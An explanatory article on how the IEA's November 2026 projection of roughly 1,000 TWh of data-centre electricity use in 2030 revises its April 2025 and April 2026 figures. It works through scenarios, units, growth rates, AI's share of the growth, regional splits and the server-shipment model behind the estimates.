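# How the IEA's November 2026 data center projection revises its earlier Energy and AI forecasts

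## The reports, scenarios and units behind the projection

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Paris that studies how the world produces and uses energy. On 19 November 2026 it published a projection that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence (AI). The projected use is double the current level, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. For scale, the world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

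The IEA had already published two figures for the same year. *Energy and AI* (April 2025) gave a central projection of about 945 TWh. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) gave around 950 TWh in the text and 945 TWh in the data table at the back. The 1,000 TWh figure comes from a third publication, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

The last two projections are easy to confuse because both show a doubling. The April 2026 projection has data center consumption growing from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, with consumption by AI-focused data centers tripling. The IEA published those numbers in the executive summary of *Key Questions*, and w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reported the doubling and the tripling on 20 April, seven months before the November Outlook appeared.

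### What the IEA publishes

The IEA has 32 member countries and 13 association countries. Its work covers oil, gas and coal as well as electricity, efficiency and energy technology. Its staff write the reports, and the IEA says *Key Questions* reflects the views of its secretariat, not necessarily those of individual member governments.

The IEA's best-known publication is the annual World Energy Outlook. The agency lists the 2026 edition, which includes the chapter *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026), as a flagship report. Data centers are a small part of the Outlook, which covers the whole energy system and makes projections decades ahead. In *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, written for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) highlights findings about the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s and about warming by 2100.

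Data centers are the whole subject of the IEA's two special reports. *Energy and AI* estimated how much electricity data centers had used in past years and projected their use to 2030, with a more exploratory extension to 2035. The follow-up, *Key Questions*, was organized around eleven questions. The first was whether recent market trends had changed the agency's outlook for data center demand, and the agency answered that its central projection "remains close to the trajectory" of the year before. The outside reviewers included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as independent specialists in the energy use of computing such as Jonathan Koomey.

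A third series covers electricity over shorter periods. Its annual report, *Electricity 2026*, forecasts demand, supply and emissions over the five years to 2030, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). A mid-year update covers only the next year or two. In the 2026 update, the IEA expected world electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

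### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

The IEA calls the numbers in its Electricity reports forecasts. A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen. A projection is what a model produces under stated assumptions, and its publisher need not believe that every assumption will hold. The IEA says that its Outlook scenarios are not forecasts. *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explores "a range of possible energy futures", and the 2026 edition takes the same approach.

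News coverage tends to blur the distinction between forecasts and projections. In Kitson's headline, emissions "will rise" by 70%, whereas Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) uses "could" and names the scenario. If consumption in 2030 came to 800 TWh, a forecast of 1,000 TWh would be wrong, but a projection of 1,000 TWh could have missed because governments or companies did something the scenario had ruled out, even though the model worked well.

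The IEA uses scenarios even for a date this close because of construction times, according to *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its April 2025 report. A data center can be running within two or three years, but power plants and grids take longer to plan and build. Their planners have to commit money before they know how many data centers will be built, and a single number would hide that uncertainty.

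The Outlook's main scenarios differ in what they assume about government policy:

- The Current Policies Scenario counts only policies that governments have already put into law or brought into force. As Evans observes, this amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon the plans they have announced but not yet enacted.
- The Stated Policies Scenario counts those policies and a broader set that governments have put forward but not all adopted. A pledge does not qualify merely because a government has made it. There has to be firm policy behind it.
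- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario runs the other way. It starts from the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100 and works back to what would have to change.

The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the *World Energy Outlook 2025* groups the first two scenarios as explorative, "business-as-usual" ones. Euronews reports that the November 2026 figure of roughly 1,000 TWh belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario.

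The April 2025 figure of 945 TWh comes from the IEA's Base Case, the central projection in *Energy and AI*. The agency also ran three sensitivity cases that changed some of the Base Case's assumptions. The IEA's descriptions don't establish whether the Base Case and the Stated Policies Scenario are similar enough to compare 945 TWh directly with 1,000 TWh. *Key Questions* defines the Base Case as a central projection that considers trends in AI development, investment, and bottlenecks in the supply of energy and computing equipment. The April 2025 chapter names the industry's near-term projections of server shipments as the key input. Neither passage mentions the Stated Policies Scenario, which the IEA defines by the policies it counts.

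There is some evidence that the Base Case is closely related to the Stated Policies Scenario. *Energy and AI* and *Key Questions* are both labeled "World Energy Outlook Special Report" on the cover, and the Base Case seems to treat government ambitions much as the Stated Policies Scenario would. For instance, the European Commission aims to triple the European Union's data center capacity in five to seven years. In the Base Case, capacity in Europe as a whole rises by about 60%, from 17 gigawatts in 2025 to 27 in 2030. That is far slower than the goal would require, so the modellers evidently did not assume it would be met. This is an inference from one region's numbers, however, and not a statement by the IEA that the Base Case uses Stated Policies assumptions.

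The comparisons are therefore not equally reliable. Comparing 945 with 950 is fair, since the agency kept its framework and updated the same case. Comparing either with 1,000 only compares headline figures, and an unknown part of the gap may come from the change of scenario. That part is probably not large, because over so few years the supply of chips and grid connections limits data centers more than the choice between enacted and announced policies does, but this too is inference.

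### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

Reports on data centers often switch between units of power and units of energy. Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and for large facilities it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a million kilowatts. Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period. A load of one gigawatt running for one hour uses one gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour. All three of the IEA's headline figures are amounts of energy used in a year.

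To turn a year's energy into average power, divide by the 8,760 hours in a year:

1,000 TWh = 1,000,000 GWh

1,000,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 GW

If data centers use 1,000 TWh a year, they draw about 114 GW on average.

By coincidence, the same number appears in the April 2026 data tables, where 114 GW is the IEA's figure for the total installed capacity of the world's data centers in 2025. Installed capacity is the combined power rating of the computing equipment and the machinery that supports it. Data centers draw much less than that on average because servers are not always busy. They used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW, or a little under half of installed capacity. The IEA expects the proportion to stay near 48% in 2030, when installed capacity reaches 226 GW in the Base Case.

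The gigawatts in a company's announcement do not translate directly into terawatt-hours. A campus with one gigawatt of installed equipment would use 8.8 TWh a year if all of it ran at full power all year, but about 4.2 TWh at the worldwide average utilization. If the gigawatt describes what the site could support when full, rather than the equipment installed now, consumption in the first years will be lower still.

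### What is inside a data center

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centers on average, according to the IEA. The rest of the computing equipment consists of separate storage systems, which use around 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines, which use up to another 5%.

The rest of a facility supports that equipment. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling is the largest supporting load. It also varies the most, from about 7% of total electricity use in an efficient facility of the largest kind to over 30% in an inefficient company data center. Other supporting equipment includes batteries and backup generators, which operators rarely use but need for power cuts, and basics such as lighting.

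Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to computing equipment. The IEA puts the world average in 2025 at 1.38, which means that for every 100 kilowatt-hours used for computing, data centers used another 38 for cooling and other support equipment.

The average combines three quite different types of data center. Hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft operate, used 200 TWh in 2025 at a PUE of 1.13. Colocation and service-provider facilities, which rent out space or computing to others, used 170 TWh at 1.49. Enterprise data centers, which businesses and institutions run for themselves, used 115 TWh at 1.89, which means their supporting equipment used nearly as much electricity as their computers.

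### AI-focused data centers and accelerated servers

The IEA measures AI's electricity use both by data center and by server. An AI-focused data center is a facility built mainly for AI, and its consumption includes cooling and everything else on the site. An accelerated server is a single machine fitted with graphics processors or other chips that carry out many calculations at once, and its consumption excludes the building around it. Servers without such chips are called conventional servers.

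A hypothetical data center built for training AI models might use 100 gigawatt-hours a year, with 70 going to accelerated servers, 10 to conventional servers that prepare data and manage the work, 8 to storage and networking, and 12 to cooling and other support. All 100 would count toward the total for AI-focused data centers, but only 70 toward the total for accelerated servers. If a bank installs a few racks of graphics processors in its ordinary data center, the electricity they use counts toward the accelerated-server total even though the building isn't included in the AI-focused total.

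Neither measure exactly matches the electricity that AI uses, because accelerated servers also do scientific computing and some AI work runs outside AI-focused data centers. In April, w.media wrote that demand linked to AI would triple, loosely paraphrasing a projection for AI-focused data centers.

The two special reports lead with different measures. In April 2025 the IEA projected that the consumption of accelerated servers would grow by 30% a year and supply almost half of the *increase* in data center demand between 2024 and 2030. In April 2026 it projected that AI-focused data centers would more than triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh, which is almost half of the *total* in 2030. Tripling in five years is growth of about 25% a year. The difference between this rate and the earlier 30% does not show that the agency became more cautious about AI, because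 the two rates describe different things over different periods.

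## How the projected figures changed from April 2025 to November 2026

The IEA projected data centers' electricity use in 2030 in four publications between April 2025 and November 2026: the two special reports and two editions of the World Energy Outlook. The projections do not all use the same starting year, and the publications describe AI's part differently.

The November 2025 Outlook projects that demand will double by 2030, according to a summary by the refrigeration institute IIR. In the November 2026 Outlook, AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

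| Publication | Base year | Use in base year | Use in 2030 | Share of world demand in 2030 | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Energy and AI*, April 2025 | 2024 | 415 TWh | 945 TWh | Just under 3% | Accelerated servers: almost half of the increase |
| *World Energy Outlook 2025*, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (a doubling) | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Key Questions*, April 2026 | 2025 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh (945 in the data table) | Around 3% | AI-focused data centers: tripling, to about 465 TWh |
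| *World Energy Outlook 2026*, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown (about half the 2030 figure) | About 1,000 TWh | Unknown | AI facilities: about three quarters of the increase |

Calculating a growth rate for the November 2026 projection requires a starting figure, and the natural substitute is the IEA's April 2026 estimate of 485 TWh for 2025. That estimate is consistent with the description of a doubling, since 1,000 is 2.06 times 485. An exact doubling would require a base of 500 TWh, and the text of *Key Questions* describes 2025 consumption as "almost 500" TWh.

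The missing share of world demand is easier to estimate. The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026). Data centers would use 3.0% of that at 1,000 TWh and 2.8% at 950 TWh. Both round to 3%, so the revision barely changes the share. The uncertainty in the world total is also larger than the revision. The forecast that Down To Earth reports starts from 28,200 TWh in 2025, whereas the IEA's mid-year update gave 28,600 TWh for the same year, a difference equal to more than four fifths of what data centers used that year.

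### Level, growth rate and increase

A revision to these projections can mean a change in the 2030 level, the yearly growth rate, or the increase from the base year. These three figures do not necessarily change together.

The IEA's projection of data center electricity consumption rose by 0.5%, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh in April 2026. It then rose by about 5%, to about 1,000 TWh, in November 2026.

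The growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would carry consumption from the base year to 2030. To find it, divide the 2030 figure by the base figure, take the root for the number of years, and subtract one:

April 2025: (945 ÷ 415)^(1/6) − 1 = 14.7% a year

April 2026: (950 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 14.4% a year

November 2026: (1,000 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 15.6% a year

The IEA's projected increase in data center electricity use, calculated by subtracting the base figure from the projected figure, was 530 TWh in the April 2025 projection, 465 TWh in April 2026 and about 515 TWh in November 2026. The November 2026 increase is measured from a base of 485 TWh.

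In April 2026, the projected level rose slightly, the growth rate fell slightly and the projected increase shrank by 65 TWh. The increase shrank because the IEA had moved its base year from 2024 to 2025, not because it had become more pessimistic. The roughly 70 TWh that data centers added in 2025 no longer counted as projected growth. Comparing the 530 TWh increase with the later 515 TWh increase would therefore suggest that the IEA had cut its projection between April 2025 and November 2026, when it had raised it.

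Measuring both projections from 2025, when data centers used 485 TWh, makes their growth comparable. The original projection of 945 TWh in 2030 implies an increase of 460 TWh, and the November projection implies an increase of 515 TWh. That is 12% more growth, although the 2030 total is only about 6% higher. The percentage doubles because data centers already use nearly half of the 2030 total, so the revision changes only the growth still to come. The 12% figure is more useful for planning power plants or grid connections.

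The extra 55 TWh a year is about three quarters of what Europe's data centers used in 2025, and equals a constant load of a little over 6 GW.

The apparent 0.5% rise in April 2026 comes from rounding. The IEA's data table gives 945 TWh, the same figure as the year before, and the text rounds it to 950. The agency had updated the inputs to its Base Case, but the result did not change. *The IEA Weighs in*, a currentclimatedp newsletter whose writer had advised on and reviewed the 2025 report while at the US State Department, treated the rise as real, saying that the IEA "upped that marginally to 950 TWh". The first visible change in the central figure came in November, and it was a rise of 5.8% measured from 945 TWh, the fairest starting point.

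### What "about 1,000" can hide

If rounding could produce an apparent revision in April, it could also distort the one in November. Kitson writes "approximately 1,000" and Euronews "roughly 1,000", and neither gives the unrounded number. How much this matters depends on how coarsely the IEA rounded:

| If the IEA rounded to the nearest | The figure lies between | Change from 945 TWh | Yearly growth from 485 TWh |
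|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TWh | 995 and 1,005 TWh | 5.3% to 6.3% | 15.5% to 15.7% |
| 50 TWh | 975 and 1,025 TWh | 3.2% to 8.5% | 15.0% to 16.1% |
| 100 TWh | 950 and 1,050 TWh | 0.5% to 11.1% | 14.4% to 16.7% |

The agency's past rounding does not show which row applies, because changing 945 to 950 is consistent with rounding to the nearest 10 or the nearest 50. A figure near 1,000 is also more likely to be rounded coarsely, because a round thousand is easy to remember.

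The November figure is above April's in every row, so the direction of the revision is fairly safe. Its size is less certain. In the widest range, it runs from almost zero to nearly double the headline 5.8%. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the estimate of current use may have changed too. If the November Outlook put current use at 500 TWh, growth to 1,000 TWh by 2030 would be 14.9% a year, only slightly faster than in the earlier projections. Part of the revision would then be a correction to the estimate of current use, and less of it would reflect changed expectations about the future.

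The change of scenario, from the Base Case to the Stated Policies Scenario, adds to the uncertainty.

### What happened in 2025

By its April 2026 report, the IEA could compare one year of its projection with an estimate of what had happened. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. The IEA's executive summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), calls the 17% growth "in line with IEA projections" but does not apply that phrase to the 50%.

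A rough check supports the agency. If consumption had grown from 415 TWh at a steady 14.7% a year, it would have reached 476 TWh in 2025, and the estimate of 485 TWh is 2% higher. But the IEA's model may not have produced steady growth, and projections based on chip orders often show faster growth in the first years because those orders have already been placed. A difference of 9 TWh is also small given that the IEA has to estimate the industry's consumption from incomplete data.

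Hyperscale, colocation and service-provider data centers accounted for nearly nine tenths of the year's increase. Hyperscale data centers went from 166 to 200 TWh, a rise of 20%, and colocation and service-provider facilities went from 144 to 170 TWh, a rise of 18%. Enterprise data centers grew by only 9 TWh, from 106 to 115 TWh.

The November revision looks less dramatic given how fast consumption grew in 2025. At that rate, consumption would reach about 1,050 TWh in 2030. Both the April 2026 and November projections have the growth rate falling from its 2025 level, but the November projection has it falling less. The yearly additions still get bigger. Data centers added about 70 TWh in 2025, and over the next five years they would have to add an average of 92 TWh a year to reach 945 TWh, or 103 TWh a year to reach 1,000 TWh.

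The projection's accuracy for 2025 is limited evidence that it will hold through 2030. Most of the servers that drew power in 2025 were already installed or on order when the IEA published its first report that April, so accuracy for that year depended more on the agency's understanding of the current market than on its view of AI's future.

### From quadrupling to tripling

The IEA appears to have sharply lowered its forecast for AI-focused data centers. In April 2025 it projected that their demand would "more than quadruple" by 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. A year later it projected that demand would triple.

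The first multiple starts from 2024 and the second from 2025. Between those two years, consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by half:

1.5 × 3 = 4.5

A center that used 100 units of electricity in 2024 and matched the average growth would use 150 in 2025 and 450 in 2030. The IEA had originally projected that use would more than quadruple from 2024 to 2030. It kept that projection for AI and reported that the first year's growth had occurred.

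The same arithmetic gives rough amounts for years in which the IEA's tables omit them. If the 465 TWh projected for AI-focused data centers in 2030 is exactly three times the 2025 figure, they used 155 TWh in 2025. Slides that the IEA presented in June 2026 allow a second estimate. They show AI-optimized data centers, the agency's other name for AI-focused ones, growing threefold from 2025 to 2030 and conventional data centers growing by 40%. Conventional centers account for the remaining 480 TWh in 2030, so they would have used 343 TWh in 2025, leaving 142 TWh for AI-focused centers. The 2030 figure for AI-focused centers is then 3.3 times the 2025 figure, which agrees with the "more than threefold" in the body of *Key Questions*.

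AI-focused data centers therefore used between 142 and 155 TWh in 2025, roughly 30% of the total, and between 95 and 103 TWh in 2024.

Growth by a factor of 4.5 over six years averages 28% a year, close to the 30% that the IEA projected in April 2025 for accelerated servers. Measured from 2025, the average falls to between 25% and 27% because it excludes the first year's 50% growth.

### AI's share of the growth

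A second apparent change is in the opposite direction. AI seemed to account for almost half of the growth in data centers' consumption in the April 2025 projection and about three quarters in the November 2026 one. Taken at face value, these shares would mean that the IEA greatly raised its estimate of AI's role.

Most of the difference comes from what the IEA counted, since the April 2025 figure covers accelerated servers alone. In that report, the IEA divided the projected increase into four parts:

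- accelerated servers, almost half
- conventional servers, around 20%
- other computing equipment, such as storage and networking, around 10%
- cooling and other infrastructure, around 20%

The last two parts serve both kinds of server. Dividing them in proportion to each kind's own growth, about five to two, assigns accelerated servers about 21 of the shared 30 percentage points. This raises their share of the total growth from "almost half" to about 70% without any change in the projection. The split is crude, since cooling needs vary between buildings and some networking equipment serves only accelerated servers.

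The April 2026 figures confirm this on a different basis, because they cover whole facilities. AI-focused data centers are projected to account for 310 to 323 TWh of the 460 TWh total increase between 2025 and 2030, or 67% to 70%. AI's share of the growth therefore rose by perhaps five to eight percentage points between April and November 2026, whereas comparing the headline figures suggests a rise of about twenty-five.

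If AI-focused data centers account for three quarters of an increase of 515 TWh, they gain 386 TWh, at least 60 TWh more than in the April projection. The total increase rose by only 55 TWh. On these numbers, AI facilities would account for the entire upward revision, and projected growth in all other data centers would be unchanged or slightly lower.

That conclusion is an inference, and it depends on the IEA having counted "AI facilities" in November the same way it counted AI-focused data centers in April. It still holds if the published figures were somewhat rounded. If the 2030 total were 975 TWh and AI's share of the increase 72%, AI facilities would gain 353 TWh, at least 30 TWh more than in April's projection, which would again account for the whole revision. If the conclusion is right, projected consumption by AI facilities in 2030 rose about 15%, from about 465 TWh to around 530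 or 540 TWh, while the projected total for all data centers rose 6%.

### Regional projections

The first report had consumption in the United States rising by around 240 TWh between 2024 and 2030, and in China by around 175 TWh. Together the two countries accounted for nearly 80% of the world's growth. Europe added more than 45 TWh and Japan around 15. The data tables of April 2026 allow a direct comparison for the three largest regions:

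| Region | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 | Increase from 2024, April 2025 report | Increase from 2024, April 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 TWh | 224 TWh | 426 TWh | Around 240 TWh | 243 TWh |
| China | 102 TWh | 117 TWh | 277 TWh | Around 175 TWh | 175 TWh |
| Europe | 68 TWh | 72 TWh | 114 TWh | More than 45 TWh | 46 TWh |
| World | 416 TWh | 485 TWh | 945 TWh | 530 TWh | 529 TWh |

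The IEA left its regional projections for 2030 unchanged, as it did the world total. This is a little surprising, because consumption in the United States grew by 22% in 2025, well above the average of 15% a year that the projection required, while consumption in China grew by 15%, below the required 18%. By keeping the 2030 figures, the April 2026 report implies that average growth will slow to 14% a year in the United States and rise to 19% in China.

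The slowdown in the United States could be realistic if grid connections and equipment run short there. It could also reflect how the IEA produces regional figures. The agency divides the world's computing equipment among regions rather than adding up forecasts for individual countries. It bases the division mainly on a market research firm's regional breakdown, then refines it with data on local markets and planned projects. A surge in construction in one country therefore affects the 2030 figure only once it appears in those sources.

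Projections for regions with little data center capacity are the most sensitive to whether proposed projects get built. In the Base Case, data centers in the Middle East use 3 TWh in 2030, up from 1.7 TWh in 2025. Developers there have proposed almost 10 GW of data centers, while only 0.4 GW is installed. If they built half of the proposed capacity by 2030 and ran it at the regional average of 45%, it would use about 20 TWh, more than six times the projection. The IEA notes that most such giant projects are at a very early stage, and that delaying or canceling a single one could transform a region's outlook. Even an error of this size would be small relative to the world total.

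The two Outlooks add less about regions. According to the IIR's summary of the November 2025 edition, data center demand doubles by 2030 "but only in the United States, China and the EU". This is probably a shortened version of a statement about where most of the growth takes place. Taken literally, it would be a considerable change from April 2025, when the IEA projected that demand would grow by 70% in Europe and more than double in Southeast Asia.

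Kitson reports that in the November 2026 projection, natural gas supplies around 60% of data centers' electricity in the United States in 2030, and renewables supply around 70% in the European Union. Kitson does not report how much electricity each region uses. If the additional 55 TWh followed the regional pattern of the April 2025 projection, about 24 TWh would go to the United States, 19 to China and 5 to Europe. The United States' part could well be larger, because American growth far exceeded the projection in 2025.

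## How AI chips are converted into electricity demand

The IEA estimates data centers' electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It works out how many are installed and multiplies that number by the power they draw. It does not count chatbot queries, so energy per AI task affects the estimate only through how many servers companies buy and how heavily they use them.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed this bottom-up approach over two decades, and the IEA applies it to the whole world. In the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), the agency called it the best option of the past two decades, but added that AI is widening the gaps in the data it needs. In simplified form, the calculation is:

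Annual energy = stock × rated power × average load × 8,760 hours × PUE

Stock is the number of machines installed. Rated power is the most a machine is designed to draw, and average load is the share of that power it draws on average over the year. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the additional electricity used by cooling and other support systems.

The IEA's data table for 2025 shows how the parts fit together. The world's data centers held computing equipment with a combined rating of 82 GW, which is stock and rated power already multiplied. That equipment used 352 TWh, or 49% of what it would have used at full power all year:

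82 GW × 49% × 8,760 hours × 1.38 ≈ 485 TWh

### Shipments, retirements and stock

Annual server shipments are the central input. The market research firm IDC supplies a series that runs from 2019 to 2028, and the IEA compares it with data from two other research firms, Omdia and SemiAnalysis, and from the Borderstep Institute in Germany. Each year's stock follows from the last:

Stock = last year's stock + shipments − retirements

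Retirements depend on how long servers last, which the agency takes from estimates for the United States. A company that buys 100 servers a year and retires each one after five years has 500 servers. If it keeps each one for six years, it has 600 without buying any more per year.

In its April 2025 Base Case, the IEA projected that the world's stock of servers would grow by more than 60% by 2030, and attributed around a third of that growth to owners keeping servers longer. A forecast based only on server sales would therefore miss about 20 percentage points of that growth.

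The number of servers is a poor guide to electricity demand because a server may hold no AI chips or eight of them. Accelerated servers still make up less than 10% of all servers in 2030, but their combined rated power grows almost fivefold from 2024, compared with a factor of 1.8 for conventional servers.

### Rated power and average load

According to the IEA, a server with two AI chips has a rated power below 2 kilowatts (kW), while one with eight can exceed 10 kW. Eight-chip servers are a growing share of accelerated servers, which raises the average rated power per server. Between 2024 and 2030, the number of servers grows by a factor of about 1.6, while the rated power of all computing equipment grows by a factor of 2.6, from 68 to 174 GW. This implies that the average server's rated power rises by roughly 60%, though the estimate is rough because the 174 GW includes storage and networking.

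Servers draw a substantial amount of power even when they have nothing to do. The IEA accounts for this with one equation:

Power drawn = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

Idle power, which a server needs for background operations, has fallen from around 60% of rated power in 2010 to around 35% in modern servers. Utilization averages below 20% in enterprise data centers and up to 50% in hyperscale ones.

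For example, a server with a maximum power of 1,000 watts and an idle power of 350 watts would draw 675 watts at 50% utilization and 480 watts at 20%. This drop in utilization would reduce its useful work by 60% but its electricity use by only 29%. Multiplying rated power by utilization alone would therefore underestimate electricity use, while assuming that servers run at full power would overestimate it.

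The maximum in the IEA's equation is the most that a server draws in operation, rather than the rating on its label. The agency notes that this distinction matters especially for accelerated servers. It may help explain why computing equipment in hyperscale data centers averaged only 52% of its rating in 2025, well below the 67.5% in the example. Average utilization below the 50% upper figure would also explain some of the gap. The IEA does not publish how much each factor contributes.

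### Storage, networking and cooling

The IEA estimates the stock of storage drives from shipments of hard disks and the split between hard disks and solid-state drives. It estimates networking equipment from the number of network ports per server and assumes this equipment runs at 100% utilization. It treats the fast links that join AI chips into clusters separately, because their number depends only on accelerated servers. Adding AI servers to the model therefore also adds networking equipment.

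The agency then multiplies the electricity used by all this equipment by PUE. It does so separately for each type of data center and each region, since warm climates need more cooling. It uses improvements reported by companies such as Google to guide how PUE changes over time. The world average was 1.53 in 2020 and falls to 1.29 in 2030.

The IEA puts the saving from lower PUE between 2024 and 2030 at around 90 TWh. The arithmetic bears this out: computing equipment uses 732 TWh in 2030, and a PUE lower by 0.12 saves 88 TWh. Even so, the growth in equipment is far larger, as the IEA's tables from April 2026 show:

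| Part of the calculation | 2025 | 2030 | Multiplies electricity use by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of all computing equipment | 82 GW | 174 GW | 2.12 |
| Average load | 49% | 48% | 0.98 |
| PUE | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Electricity use | 485 TWh | 945 TWh | 1.95 |

All of the projected growth comes from the first row. Average load and PUE both reduce it slightly.

### A worked example: one million AI chips

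Nvidia's Blackwell chips were the current generation when the IEA published its April 2026 report. Each has a rated power of 1,000 watts. Nvidia puts 72 of them in a rack, the refrigerator-sized cabinet that holds computing equipment, and the whole rack is rated at 130 kW. With the 2025 averages for hyperscale data centers, an average load of 52% and a PUE of 1.13, a million chips work out as follows:

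1,000,000 chips ÷ 72 chips per rack ≈ 13,900 racks

13,900 racks × 130 kW ≈ 1.81 GW

1.81 GW × 52% × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.2 TWh

8.2 TWh × 1.13 ≈ 9.3 TWh

A million chips would use about 9.3 TWh a year, roughly what India's data centers used in 2024 and 1.9% of the global data center total for 2025.

The result depends heavily on what the calculation includes, because the chips account for only 55% of the rack's rated power. The rest goes to ordinary processors, networking and other equipment. The 52% load is also doubtful for AI because it is an average over everything that hyperscale data centers do, including web hosting and file storage, whereas the IEA describes accelerated servers as already highly utilized. The 80% in the table below is an illustration, not an IEA figure.

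| Change to the example | Electricity use per year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 TWh |
| Count only the chips' own 1,000 watts | 5.1 TWh |
| Average load of 80% | 14.3 TWh |
| PUE of 1.49, the average for colocation and service-provider facilities | 12.3 TWh |
| Half the chips wait all year for a powered building | 4.6 TWh |

### How far ahead shipments can guide the projection

Projecting electricity demand from demand for AI would be harder than projecting it from chip shipments. The IEA notes that AI models differ greatly and that data on their uptake and electricity intensity are limited. Chip makers' order books and known factory limits make shipments easier to foresee, at least for a while.

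This makes 2027 fairly predictable. Many of the servers that will run that year are already in place or on order. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, so investor enthusiasm in 2026 can do little to raise the number of chips available in 2027. If that enthusiasm fades, companies could still cancel orders, but they would still have the servers already in place.

Shipments are a weaker guide for 2030 because IDC's series stopped at 2028. In April 2025 the IEA extended the trend to 2029 and 2030. A year later it said its industry projections covered the next five years, which would take them to 2030, but its method annex still listed the IDC series to 2028.

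In the April 2026 Base Case, annual shipments of AI chips grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, when manufacturers ship around 20 GW of accelerated servers. If power per chip stayed constant, 2025 shipments would have been about 9 GW. Growth from 9 to 20 GW at a constant annual rate adds up to 75 GW over the five years from 2026 to 2030. About half of that, 37 GW, ships in 2029 and 2030, the years furthest from today's order books. This equipment accounts for a somewhat smaller share of the electricity that new AI servers use in 2030, because servers installed during that year run for only part of it.

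Current projections are of little help for 2035. If servers last six years, almost every machine running at the end of that year will have shipped after 2029, and many will use chips that engineers have not yet designed. The IEA labels its 2035 numbers exploratory.

### The chip assumptions in each publication

The two special reports use the same method but describe AI hardware in different terms:

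| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment data | IDC to 2028, then a continued trend | Industry projections for five years, including new data from Omdia |
| Growth in AI hardware | Rated power of accelerated servers in place: almost fivefold, 2024 to 2030 | AI chips shipped per year: 2.2-fold, 2025 to 2030 |
| Rated power of all computing equipment in 2030 | 174 GW | 174 GW |
| PUE in 2030 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

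The fivefold increase is in installed equipment, which accumulates from year to year, while the 2.2-fold increase is in annual shipments, so the two figures are consistent.

The two reports also share 2030 figures that the table doesn't show. In the Base Case, both put the rated power of computing equipment at 77 GW in hyperscale data centers, 65 GW in colocation and 32 GW in enterprise. They also use the same PUE for each type. Only a few regional figures differ, such as consumption in Central and South America, which the new report lowers from 3.3 to 2.7 TWh.

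A full recalculation with new shipment data would be unlikely to reproduce every one of those values. The IEA says it updated the Base Case, but also that the case still offers "a balanced assessment" of strong momentum and physical limits. The most likely explanation, inferred from the tables, is that the agency weighed the new evidence, decided it did not justify a different result for 2030, and changed only the distribution among regions.

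In April 2026, the new evidence led the IEA to lower its Lift-Off case, in which companies adopt AI faster and supply chains adapt to meet demand. It cut the computing equipment in that case in 2030 from 233 to 185 GW, citing physical constraints and local opposition to data centers. Chip shortages lowered this high case but did not change the agency's central one.

The November Outlook adds less detail about hardware. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA still lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth, along with delayed grid connections. Press accounts give no new figures for chip shipments or power per chip, so it remains unclear why the agency raised the total.

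According to the formula, data centers would need about 11 GW of extra computing equipment if they used 55 TWh more in 2030, assuming the load and PUE that the April report gives for hyperscale facilities. That would add 6% to the 174 GW in the Base Case and is equivalent to about six million of the Blackwell chips in the worked example. Manufacturers would have to ship about 2 GW more in each of the five years.

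### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs nearby memory that delivers data very quickly. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips, and then package it with the processor. Packaging is the last stage of production, in which the silicon gets a casing that distributes power and carries away heat. The scarcest of processors, memory and packaging limits how many AI servers can be built, so adding packaging capacity does not help if memory has run out.

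According to the IEA, packaging for high-end chips was a constraint in 2025, and memory became another in the second half of the year. The leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as conventional memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months of supply to around three weeks by late 2025.

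The IEA expects the memory shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers are building new factories, but construction takes two years. In June 2026 the IEA's chart of bottlenecks still included both memory and advanced packaging.

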